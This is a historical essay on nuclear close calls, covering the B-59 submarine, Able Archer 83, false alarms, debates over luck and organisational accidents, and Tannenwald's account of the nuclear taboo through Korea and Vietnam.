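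In the most popular version of what followed, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo and needed the consent of two other officers. One agreed, but the other, Vasili Arkhipov, refused and so prevented a nuclear war. The story goes back to the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, but his main witness, Vadim Orlov, who headed the boat's radio-intercept group, described no vote and no lone refusal in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, which Mozgovoi published in 2002. Orlov recalled that the batteries were nearly flat, the temperature in the compartments was 45 to 50 degrees, and men were fainting from the bad air. He said the explosions felt like sitting in a metal barrel while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. After about four hours of this, there was a stronger blast. Savitsky, who could not reach the General Staff, shouted that the war might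 already have begun and ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. He then got his temper under control, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

In a second account, the danger came after the submarine had surfaced. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave this account in a 2012 interview summarised by the National Security Archive. Savitsky climbed to the conning tower with Arkhipov and met searchlights, low-flying aircraft and gunfire. He believed the Americans were attacking, and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo to be prepared. A signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow ladder, so Savitsky could not get below at once. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called him back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

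Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in Moscow in 1997. He described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the tower and firing more than 300 shells. He said the commander, blinded and shocked, could have instinctively ordered a dive, and that once the boat was under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at it or past it. Arkhipov did not say that Savitsky had given such an order, and he left out his own part. He mentioned nuclear weapons only when referring to the headline of an article by Mozgovoi, which he resented.

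There are good reasons to doubt that B-59 came within moments of firing. Orlov and Ketov gave their accounts decades later and disagree about where the boat was and what provoked the captain. Ketov was not aboard, and Orlov did not witness the exchange on the tower. In both versions Savitsky calmed down quickly, and in Ketov's the order got no further than the tower. The report the commanders drafted for their superiors in December 1962 did not mention the incident.

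That silence is weak evidence, though, since the commanders tried to suppress the story for almost forty years. The National Security Archive lists Orlov's version as "controversial" but still concludes that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo, and accounts from two other crew members support this. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, used eyewitness interviews and documents from both sides to conclude that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear torpedoes more than once. There is fairly good evidence that an exhausted captain, out of contact with Moscow, briefly believed he was at war and thought of his nuclear weapon, and that Arkhipov helped to restrain him, but not enough to show how much further he would have gone.

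### The settlement and Kennedy's odds

On the evening of 27 October Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kennedy said the United States would publicly promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. He added privately that the American missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months, provided Moscow never presented this as part of a bargain. Khrushchev accepted the next morning and had his reply read on Moscow radio to save time. The missiles in Turkey were gone by the following April. The Soviet tactical warheads stayed in Cuba until the start of December without Washington knowing they were there.

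Only a few of Kennedy's advisers knew about the Turkish part of the deal, and they denied it for years. Many people therefore concluded that firmness alone had made Khrushchev back down, although both sides had made concessions. A leader who believed this might expect an opponent in a later crisis to back down without getting anything in return.

The best-known estimate of the danger is Kennedy's own, reported by his adviser and speechwriter Theodore Sorensen in the 1965 book *Kennedy*. Sorensen wrote that the president later put the odds of the Soviet Union going all the way to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Kennedy had seen better information than almost anyone, but the estimate was not based on a calculation, and it was reported by a loyal aide after Kennedy's death. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought the risk had been small because both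 leaders were prudent and kept final control.

Each man lacked some of the relevant facts at the time. Kennedy did not know about the tactical warheads or the nuclear torpedoes, which would have made an invasion look more dangerous to him. He also could not know how anxious Khrushchev was to settle. Bundy was right about the two leaders' intentions, but neither leader approved the shooting down of the U-2 over Cuba, and neither had any part in the restraint shown aboard B-59.

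### Able Archer 83

US-Soviet relations were again very bad by the autumn of 1983. That spring three US carrier groups had rehearsed all-out war in the Pacific, and navy aircraft had flown a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, apparently because the Soviets mistook it for a spy plane. NATO was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill.

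Andropov had led the KGB, the Soviet security service, until 1982. In 1981 speeches published by the National Security Archive (2018), he told its officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear attack. The programme that followed, known as RYaN after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", had agents watch for signs such as changes at blood banks and missile depots. In February 1983 KGB headquarters warned its stations that the West might prepare an attack under cover of military exercises.

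Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. According to the historian Simon Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the 1983 scenario began with proxy wars in the Middle East and a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. Soviet forces then entered West Germany and used chemical weapons. NATO responded with chemical weapons of its own, struck cities in Eastern Europe with nuclear weapons and, when that failed to stop the advance, launched an all-out attack. The exercise consisted of messages between command posts and moved no troops, but it was the last part of a much larger series of exercises that did.

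In the 1983 exercise, NATO used new message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war, and its forces simulated moving through each stage of alert, whereas earlier exercises had begun at the highest. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that aircraft had flown 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence during the wider series of exercises, and that some US crews taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The White House kept Ronald Reagan, his vice president and the Joint Chiefs out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

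### The Soviet alert

On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Regiments had orders to arm one squadron each and keep it ready to attack within 30 minutes. If the order applied to every regiment, it covered at least 108 aircraft. A squadron at Neuruppin got permission to leave off a jamming device because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. American analysts inferred from this that the squadron was loading weapons it had never carried before.

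These details come from a memorandum by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Perroots was intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe in 1983. When he saw the report on 5 November, he told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer and that there was too little evidence to justify raising the American alert. According to a second intelligence report, in December, the Soviet 4th Air Army had also gone on alert, with preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Perroots wrote in 1989 that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this at the time.

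According to Jones and colleagues, Soviet helicopters also carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them, and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, flew more than 36 intelligence missions and suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November. Viktor Yesin, then an officer in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his unit and others went on combat alert, though he never came close to launching.

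Two US intelligence estimates in 1984 found that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was largely propaganda. Perroots was dissatisfied with the estimates and wrote his memorandum as he retired. It prompted a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), whose members read hundreds of documents and drew on more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. In 1990 the board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It had little doubt that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that at least some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It also criticised the 1984 estimates for explaining away awkward facts and failing to warn the president that they could be wrong.

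### Did Moscow fear an attack?

The board had no Soviet documents and no witnesses from inside the Soviet leadership. Miles used the archives of former Warsaw Pact states and the recollections of Soviet officials, and concluded that nobody in power in Moscow had believed an attack was coming.

Much of the case for a war scare began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said that KGB headquarters had sent an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases, and that Moscow feared a countdown to nuclear war. Nobody has found the telegram, and KGB officers in Washington did not remember one. Gordievsky also made RYaN central to the story, but Miles found that it was still a research project in 1983. Officials were arguing about which signs to watch and did not settle the list of 292 until 1986. Markus Wolf, the East German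 spy chief, called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time".

Warsaw Pact intelligence also understood Able Archer well. East German officers knew the script in advance and noted that the nuclear phase served the aims of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the world. The Czechoslovak report on the exercise was little more than a page long. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers were listening to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order.

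The leadership also did not behave as if it was afraid. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, met on 15 November and discussed domestic business. It had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, so it would presumably have met about an expected nuclear attack. Mikhail Gorbachev, already a member, said the matter never came up. Miles adds that in September the General Staff had readily accepted Petrov's judgement that the satellite alarm was false, which would be odd for officers expecting a first strike.

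Miles explains the alert as ordinary counter-signalling during a large exercise, with extra caution over the Soviet national holiday on 7 November. The alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear use, when frightened commanders would have kept it going. According to the American review, however, flights were suspended until the 10th, which fits this explanation less neatly. The dates of the exercise are also disputed. British intelligence dated it from 2 to 11 November, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, rejects those dates based on a US Air Force report, and Miles puts the start on the 7th. If he is right, the aircraft in East Germany went on alert five days before Able Archer began, perhaps in anticipation of it or in response to the wider manoeuvres.

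The National Security Archive answers that Soviet documents do show fear. On 19 November the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for attack. That could have been propaganda against the new missiles, but the same point appeared in a confidential General Staff journal for Soviet officers in February 1984. Still, the archive accepts that there is no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. Both sides cite Yesin, who described the combat alert but also said that Soviet commanders knew NATO was only exercising.

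Miles makes a strong case that the top leadership did not expect an attack and did not consider striking first. His evidence about the air force is weaker. Perroots pointed out that Gordievsky knew nothing of the military alert, which American intelligence had detected separately, so discrediting Gordievsky does not explain the alert. The State Department's historians judge that Soviet forces reacted differently than in previous years and that the reason remains unclear. Russian military and KGB files that might settle the matter are still closed. In November 2025 the National Security Archive reported that the State Department had deleted the pages with Perroots's memorandum from its official history.

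Even if Miles is right, the episode may show little about how stable deterrence was. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's account but asks how severely a familiar annual exercise could have tested deterrence. He suggests that Petrov's alarm, which nobody in Moscow had expected, may be more revealing. It is also unclear what might have happened if Minter had put American aircraft on alert, since Soviet officers would then have seen real preparations alongside simulated ones.

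### Missing information, delegated authority and time pressure

Officials in both years made decisions without knowing important facts, which added to the danger in 1962 but may have reduced it in 1983. In 1962 their ignorance made an invasion of Cuba look safer than it was. In 1983 Perroots had only part of the intelligence about the Soviet alert, and the rest might have persuaded him to raise the American alert level. The board called his decision not to "fortuitous, if ill-informed". More information would have helped in 1983 only if it had included some sign of why the Soviet aircraft were arming. Washington could not supply that, since none of Reagan's daily intelligence briefings during the exercise mentioned Able Archer or the Soviet response.

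In both cases, people well below the national leaders could take steps that the other side might read as preparation for war. Two generals could have an aircraft shot down, a submarine captain could call for a nuclear torpedo, and Minter could raise his force's alert level at his own discretion. Governments delegate such powers because distant commanders may lose contact or have to act at once. Delegation also left the decision to people who could see what was happening. Arkhipov could recognise a signal from the conning tower, which nobody in Moscow could have done. The outcome depended heavily on who was present, and Arkhipov was on B-59 only because the brigade's chief of staff happened to sail on that boat.

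During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to think, but their messages took hours to encode, deliver and translate, while officers at sea and in the air had only minutes. The two governments set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline", in 1963. It sped up messages between leaders but could not help a submarine out of radio contact or lengthen a missile's flight time. In January 1983 Andropov told a West German politician that the new American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for missiles from the United States.

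The KGB told its stations that earlier warning would give the Soviet Union more time to take what it called retaliatory measures, a phrase the National Security Archive interprets as striking first. In a study of how a war in Europe would unfold, the CIA found a strong Soviet bias towards pre-emption, and judged that the new missiles gave Moscow a further reason to strike once NATO's use of nuclear weapons seemed imminent. This is hard to reconcile with Podvig's evidence that Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions on their own soil before launching. Podvig's evidence may apply to a warning in peacetime, and the CIA's findings to a war already under way. If so, the Soviet habit of waiting, which made the false alarms less dangerous, might not have lasted once fighting had begun.

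## How close the close calls came, and whether they are becoming rarer

People can agree on every fact of an incident and still disagree about how close it came to nuclear war, because that depends on what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Two reviews of the record reach almost opposite conclusions. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House, describes 13 cases of near nuclear use and concludes that the world has been lucky. It credits individuals who used their own judgement, often against procedure. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examines 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and rejects luck as the explanation. He argues that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have, with rare exceptions, been careful and responsible, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close"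 to "very distant".

### What counts as close

Lewis and colleagues looked for cases in which someone considered using nuclear weapons and nearly did so because of a misjudgement or misperception. They left out accidents with the weapons themselves, such as the Goldsboro crash. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they thought it was driven by deliberate hedging rather than misunderstanding.

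| Period | Cases in the Chatham House report |
|---|---|
| 1960s | Soviet submarines near Cuba; the U-2 over Siberia; British bombers on alert during the Cuban crisis; a false warning through the spy Oleg Penkovsky |
| 1970s | The Arab–Israeli war of 1973; the simulated attack at NORAD in 1979 |
| 1980s | The failed chip at NORAD in 1980; Petrov's alarm; Able Archer 83 |
| 1990s | The failed coup in Moscow in 1991; the Norwegian rocket in 1995; the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan in 1999 |
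| 2000s | The military standoff between India and Pakistan in 2001–02 |

Some of these cases fit the definition poorly. In 1973, according to a government aide interviewed decades later, the Israeli defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to authorise preparations for a nuclear demonstration. Nobody had misread a signal, and Meir, who had the authority to decide, refused.

Penkovsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had a code for warning of an imminent Soviet attack. The code was two telephone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. The calls came in November 1962, after his arrest. The head of the British intelligence station in Moscow guessed that the Soviets had the code and did not report the warning to London. Penkovsky's American handler did report it, and the handler's superiors made further checks. Neither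 response led to an alert, so the case does not show that the station head prevented anything by ignoring procedure.

Tertrais's review starts from every alleged crisis, so it probably includes more weak cases than a list of near uses would, which may partly explain why the two reviews reach different conclusions. Lewis and colleagues also seem to be asking a different question from Tertrais. An incident can be close because few steps remained before a launch, or because the remaining steps could easily have followed. Lewis and colleagues pay more attention to how easily someone else might have decided otherwise, while Tertrais pays more attention to how carefully people made their decisions.

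### Petrov's alarm on both readings

Lewis and colleagues treat the Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983 as a clear example of one person's judgement preventing disaster. They write that Petrov had to report the attack at once, that the leadership would have had eight to ten minutes to retaliate, and that an ordinary operator might not have analysed the data as well. Bruce Blair, quoted in Nautilus' *Why Hasn’t the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet?*, called the alarm "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war", because the Soviet Union was expecting an attack and ready to respond quickly. A 2019 post at Arms Control Wonk argues that deterrence theory cannot explain why people like Petrov and Arkhipov held back, and credits their sense of common humanity. Petrov himself gave more technical reasons, such as the small number of missiles.

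Much of this reading depends on the claim, made by both Nautilus and Arms Control Wonk, that Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors. Lewis and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. In their account of the incident, they write that Petrov reported a false alarm, but in their findings they praise a decision not to pass information on. According to Podvig, the alarm had already gone up the chain automatically, and Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions before ordering a launch. Lewis and colleagues also allow that someone higher up could have reached the same conclusion as Petrov.

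By Tertrais's standard, this incident was fairly far from nuclear use, because the people involved judged correctly and nobody began the launch procedure. The evidence favours that reading but is not conclusive.

The submarine B-59 is harder to fit into Tertrais's account. Its captain had a nuclear torpedo and no contact with Moscow, which left far fewer steps before nuclear use. Tertrais allows for "rare exceptions", but a single exception could have started a war. Even though almost every incident was far from nuclear war, the overall danger could still have been serious if the few exceptions could easily have led to one. Historians may never settle how easily. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* points out that they still disagree about what caused the First World War, despite millions of pages of documents, and explaining why a war did not happen is harder still.

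### Accidents that nobody foresees

Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines whether even a rich and disciplined organisation can keep nuclear weapons safe. Some organisation theorists argue that "high reliability" organisations can run hazardous technology with almost no serious accidents if their leaders put safety first, install backups, train people strictly and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow disagreed. He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, and called these "normal accidents". The parts of such systems affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee (complexity), and one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to intervene (tight coupling).

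US nuclear forces were a hard test for Perrow's theory because they had ample money, military discipline and strong reasons to avoid accidents. Sagan still found many dangerous incidents. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. The resulting alarm reached an air base in Wisconsin as a signal that war might have begun, and pilots ran to their aircraft before an official drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, operators at an American radar station detected a satellite near Cuba just as a test tape was simulating a missile attack. They reported a real attack, and officials worked out the mistake only after no explosion followed.

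In Duluth, a precaution against saboteurs caused the alarm. Similarly, in the June 1980 failure at NORAD, a faulty chip corrupted messages that were sent to check that the lines worked. Adding safeguards can therefore create new ways for a system to fail. Lewis and colleagues add another kind of accident, described by the sociologist John Downer, in which engineers rely on a reasonable assumption that turns out to be false. Tests that depend on the same assumption may not reveal the error. The Soviet satellite software that failed in difficult lighting may be an example.

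Defenders of the safeguards reply that none of these mistakes led to a launch, and that this was partly by design. In 1979 and 1980, for example, officers could check NORAD's computers against direct sensor data. NTI's *A Perfect Record* quotes a former US Air Force chief of staff who considered the chance of a long-range missile launch without the president's authorisation "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". That assurance does not cover a launch that a president orders because of a false warning. NTI also notes that former defence secretaries Robert McNamara and William Perry stressed the role of luck.

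Sagan makes a good case that accidents kept happening in an organisation that was trying hard to prevent them. The evidence is weaker on how often such accidents would start a war, because in every known case people found the mistake before anyone launched a weapon. A theory that predicts a catastrophic accident eventually, with no time frame, is also hard to refute with 81 years of history.

### Luck and control

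Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist who co-wrote the Chatham House report, argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that people are overconfident about managing nuclear crises partly because they overlook luck. He counts avoiding an explosion as luck if it depended on something other than the controls governments relied on, or on those controls failing. The officers who compared NORAD's warning with sensor data in 1979 were using a control as intended. Arkhipov's presence on B-59 was luck, since nobody had put him there to restrain the captain. If Soviet officers doubted the 1983 alarm because their equipment often failed, as Podvig suggests, that was luck too.

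Sometimes the evidence is too thin to tell judgement from luck. According to Lewis and colleagues, Soviet intelligence analysts apparently did not tell the Politburo about warnings during Able Archer that war might be imminent. One historian attributed this to "common sense or incompetence".

Not every good decision by an individual was luck, since governments put people in the chain of command partly to question what machines report. It matters more whether most people in the same position would have done the same. In 1980 several command posts independently rejected the false warning within minutes, so the outcome probably did not depend on one unusual officer. There is a little evidence of this kind for the submarines too. Nikolai Shumkov, the captain of another boat that the Americans were hunting, also ordered torpedoes made ready. Lewis and colleagues report that he mainly wanted to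 avoid looking reluctant in front of the boat's political officer. This makes it somewhat less likely that a captain who prepared a nuclear torpedo was about to fire it, though it is worrying that a captain might prepare one for appearances.

A different reply is that fear has restrained leaders fairly regularly. d'Ambruoso (2021) argues in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* that leaders' fear of crises spinning out of control has helped contain them, and that crises have pushed rivals towards accommodation, such as setting up hotlines. If so, the absence of nuclear war has a cause that would also operate in future crises. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, finds it sobering that Kennedy could start a confrontation while believing the chance of war was at least one in three. But Kennedy gave that estimate after the crisis, so it does not show what he believed when he chose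 the blockade.

Fear also does little to prevent nuclear use when people do not know they are in danger, or when junior officers are acting on their own. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) points out that scholars tend to assume all such crises follow the same logic but disagree about what it is. Fear may well explain why Khrushchev settled, but it seems to have pushed Savitsky towards using his torpedo before he calmed down.

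### Are close calls becoming rarer?

The forecaster Peter Wildeford thinks accidental nuclear war has become less likely. In *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* (2022), he counts ten past incidents that had some real chance of leading to a nuclear exchange. The danger was highest in the 1960s, and none of the ten happened after 1995. Most involved computer errors that made harmless events look like an attack, which better technology should make less common. Wildeford also points to the fall in the world's arsenals, from over 63,000 warheads in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, and to the easing of tensions after the Cold War. He published the post three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and he acknowledges in it that this more peaceful period may be ending.

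This trend looks stronger or weaker depending on what counts as an incident. The Chatham House list includes two confrontations between India and Pakistan after 1995. India's accidental missile launch into Pakistan, less than three months before Wildeford wrote, is at least worth considering for such a list.

Better sensors would have prevented some of the known false alarms, but not the American ones of 1979 and 1980, when the sensors were working correctly. A commenter on Wildeford's post, "abukeki", argued that warning systems have since grown into larger networks with more points of failure, so more accurate sensors need not mean fewer false alarms. Nobody outside the governments concerned has the data to check this.

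Secrecy is a more serious problem for the argument. Another commenter, "oeg", pointed out that the United States generally declassifies documents after 25 years, while other nuclear-armed states are less open. Available records are also hard to search, and Sagan thought the cases in *The Limits of Safety* were probably a small part of the total. McNamara didn't learn about the Soviet battlefield warheads in Cuba for thirty years, and Orlov's account of B-59 took forty to appear. A serious incident in 2010 could easily still be secret. But some incidents become public quickly. Journalists were asking about the American false alarms within months, and Yeltsin spoke about the Norwegian rocket the next day. The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence of improvement in relatively open countries, but very weak evidence for closed ones.

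All ten of Wildeford's incidents involved the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, and six were primarily American. Nine of the 13 on the Chatham House list also involved only those countries, and none involved China, France or North Korea. The two superpowers had most of the weapons and kept many of them on high alert, so one would expect them to have most of the incidents, but it is harder to believe that the other states had almost none. China has reported no near-misses, but Lewis and colleagues found that American officials could not reach Beijing on the hotline after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter collided with a US spy plane in 2001.

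The number of states that could launch by mistake may also be growing. China appears to be preparing for launch on warning, so a false alarm there could lead to a launch more quickly. "Abukeki" guessed that this raises the overall danger by at least half, but gave no data. Sagan has argued that newer nuclear states are more prone to accidents because they have less money for safeguards and often have weaker civilian control over their armed forces. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz replied that these states have far fewer weapons to look after and strong reasons to protect them. India's stray missile lends some support to Sagan's argument.

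Established nuclear states can also become careless when they feel safe. In August 2007 an American B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles. Nobody had authorised the flight to carry nuclear warheads, and the crew apparently did not know the warheads were aboard.

Lewis and colleagues concluded that it is impossible to say whether the risk of near-misses has increased, because nobody knows how many there have been. The trend probably differs by type of incident. Accidents like the one at Goldsboro have very likely become rarer, since the United States stopped routine flights with live bombs and adopted stricter safety standards. There are plausible reasons to expect fewer false alarms, but no recent counts to confirm a decline. The number of dangerous misjudgements in crises depends on how many crises there are,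 so a quiet period after the Cold War is weak evidence of how the same governments would behave in a more hostile one.

### What people learn from a near-miss

Surviving a near-miss can make people less careful. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), using scenarios about space missions. Participants rated a manager whose mission had escaped failure only by luck much more like a successful manager than a failed one. Participants who knew of earlier near-misses also made riskier choices than those who did not. They seem to have felt safer, although the hazard had not changed.

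Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on how people interpret the near-miss. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin used scenarios about hurricanes and oil drilling. Participants took more risk when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

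These experiments were not about nuclear weapons, and a head of state in a real crisis has more at stake than a volunteer reading a scenario. Kalanyos, in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, finds that experiences of nuclear luck can make decision-makers more careful and risk-averse. The two results are compatible if leaders who felt endangered saw the event as an almost-disaster, while officials who heard about it later saw a system that had worked. Sagan interpreted the June 1980 alarm in the first way, and Hart and Goldwater in the second.

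The lesson may be less likely to reach leaders who have not lived through such an event. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that many leaders of newer nuclear states head personal regimes in which institutions and public opinion do little to restrain them. Their biases, including overconfidence and the "illusion of validity" (trusting one's own judgement more than the evidence justifies), therefore have more influence on policy. Secrecy makes such confidence harder to correct. Nuclear-armed states keep their risk assessments from the public, whereas airlines investigate accidents in depth and share the findings openly.

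## How the norm against nuclear use works

A false alarm or an accident could cause a nuclear explosion that no leader wanted. Since August 1945, leaders have also considered using nuclear weapons on purpose, several times against enemies that had none, but they have always held back. Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral prohibition, the nuclear taboo, is a necessary part of the explanation. Her critics think concern for reputation, the convenience of a clear line between nuclear and conventional weapons, or a lack of military need better explains the restraint.

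*The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) starts from four facts that deterrence explains poorly. Nuclear-armed states have lost wars without using their nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Non-nuclear states have attacked nuclear-armed ones. Small states without a nuclear protector do not live in daily fear of nuclear attack. Several states that could have built nuclear weapons, such as Sweden and Switzerland, chose not to. *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts* (Paul 1995) counts ten significant wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1950 to 1991, and the non-nuclear side started five. Tannenwald's 2007 book, also called *The Nuclear Taboo*, adds the later American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq to the cases of restraint.

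### What makes it a taboo

For Tannenwald, a taboo is an especially forceful norm that protects people from something they regard as dangerous. People obey it without weighing the costs and benefits each time, and they expect terrible consequences if anyone breaks it. The nuclear taboo is the belief that nobody should use nuclear weapons first. She distinguishes this belief from the decades of non-use, since states could have refrained for other reasons.

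The word "taboo" does not fit perfectly. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, concedes that states may own nuclear weapons and prepare to use them, which is unusual for something under a taboo. The legal prohibition is also incomplete, since the World Court found in 1996 that nuclear use was generally unlawful but could not decide about a case in which a state's survival was at stake. Tannenwald keeps the word because American leaders used it from the early 1950s and thought it described a real constraint.

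In her account, the taboo forbids first use and also shapes how people classify weapons and states. Nuclear weapons of any size count as "weapons of mass destruction", and a state that used them would no longer count as civilised. As a side effect, other kinds of destruction look acceptable by comparison, because nuclear weapons attract most of the moral attention.

### How the prohibition arose

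In 1945 people could have treated the atomic bomb as a larger version of the bombs that had already destroyed German and Japanese cities, or as a weapon like poison gas, which armies used in the First World War but largely avoided in the Second. President Harry Truman's decisions favoured the second view. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki he halted further atomic attacks, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. He later gave custody of the bombs to a civilian agency. In 1948 a United Nations commission formally defined weapons of mass destruction to include atomic, chemical and biological weapons.

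Public protest grew after the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, as fallout from testing spread around the world. By the mid-1950s most Americans told pollsters they opposed using nuclear weapons first, well before most of their leaders did. Soviet diplomacy also helped build opposition to nuclear weapons. In 1950 a communist-led peace organisation launched a petition to ban the bomb, which quickly gathered 500 million signatures. The Soviet government wanted to discredit American weapons while it built its own, but the petition also appealed to people with no interest in helping the Soviets.

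The Eisenhower administration tried to stop the prohibition from taking hold. In 1953 it adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", and John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, spent years arguing that small nuclear weapons were not morally different from conventional ones. The campaign failed. In 1958 Eisenhower said that the new thermonuclear weapons were not as powerful as world opinion, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused their nuclear tests.

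Tannenwald takes this history as evidence against the view that international norms merely serve the strongest states. That seems right for the 1950s, although the Soviet Union was also powerful and stood to gain from the prohibition. From the 1960s the United States also found the prohibition useful, and accepted some legal limits on nuclear use partly to persuade other states not to build the weapons. Each crisis that passed without nuclear use also added to the precedent. Tannenwald also allows for chance, arguing that the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

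### Japan and Korea

To test her theory, Tannenwald looks at the reasons officials gave in private. If practical considerations explained everything, officials should have discussed targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war without mentioning a prohibition. If the taboo mattered, they should have mentioned it, either because they worried about how others would react or because they saw the prohibition itself as a reason not to use nuclear weapons. She also asks whether supporters or opponents of nuclear use had to justify themselves.

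In 1945, people who opposed using the atomic bomb had to make the case against it. Officials had long assumed that they would use the bomb as soon as one was ready, and American bombers had already killed 80,000 to 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single raid that March. A few scientists and officials had moral doubts, but these had no effect. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other" explosive weapon.

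Five years later American officials were much more hesitant to use the bomb, even though Chinese troops had entered the Korean War in late 1950 and threatened the American-led forces with disaster, and the Soviet Union still had little ability to strike the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff held back for military reasons, arguing that the stockpile was small and Europe might need it, that Korea offered few useful targets, and that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Officials also worried about foreign opinion. One State Department officer warned that the world would react very differently to an atomic attack than to a conventional one with the same results, because people saw the bomb as a "peculiar monster". When Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was considering atomic weapons, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed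 to Washington.

Truman's restraint had limits. In April 1951 General Matthew Ridgway, the commander in Korea, received authority to retaliate with atomic weapons if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

Tannenwald suggests that even the military objections partly reflected the emerging taboo. Officers tended to find good targets in Korea if they favoured nuclear use and none if they opposed it. American forces were also unprepared to use atomic bombs on a battlefield, partly because Truman had been reluctant to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. Her argument is plausible but hard to test, since almost any practical obstacle could be traced back to someone's earlier distaste for nuclear weapons.

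Eisenhower had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1953 his National Security Council discussed their use seven times. He argued that atomic weapons were cheaper than conventional ones for the same job, and agreed with Dulles that the administration would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" surrounding them. In May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the Korean truce talks broke down. China accepted terms a few weeks later.

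These discussions are strong evidence that leaders felt a prohibition, because they complained about it to colleagues in secret, where they didn't need a public excuse. They are weaker evidence that the prohibition stopped leaders from using nuclear weapons, since they had approved a plan to do so. Tannenwald accepts that the plan was not carried out partly because China decided to settle. She claims only that the taboo discouraged leaders from resorting casually to nuclear weapons and so gained time.

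### Vietnam and the Gulf

In Vietnam, the United States accepted defeat by a small non-nuclear enemy. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Kennedy and Johnson, thought low-yield nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He recalled very little fear that the Soviet Union or China would respond with nuclear weapons. Officials did fear a wider war with China, though the Joint Chiefs thought this less likely than civilian leaders did.

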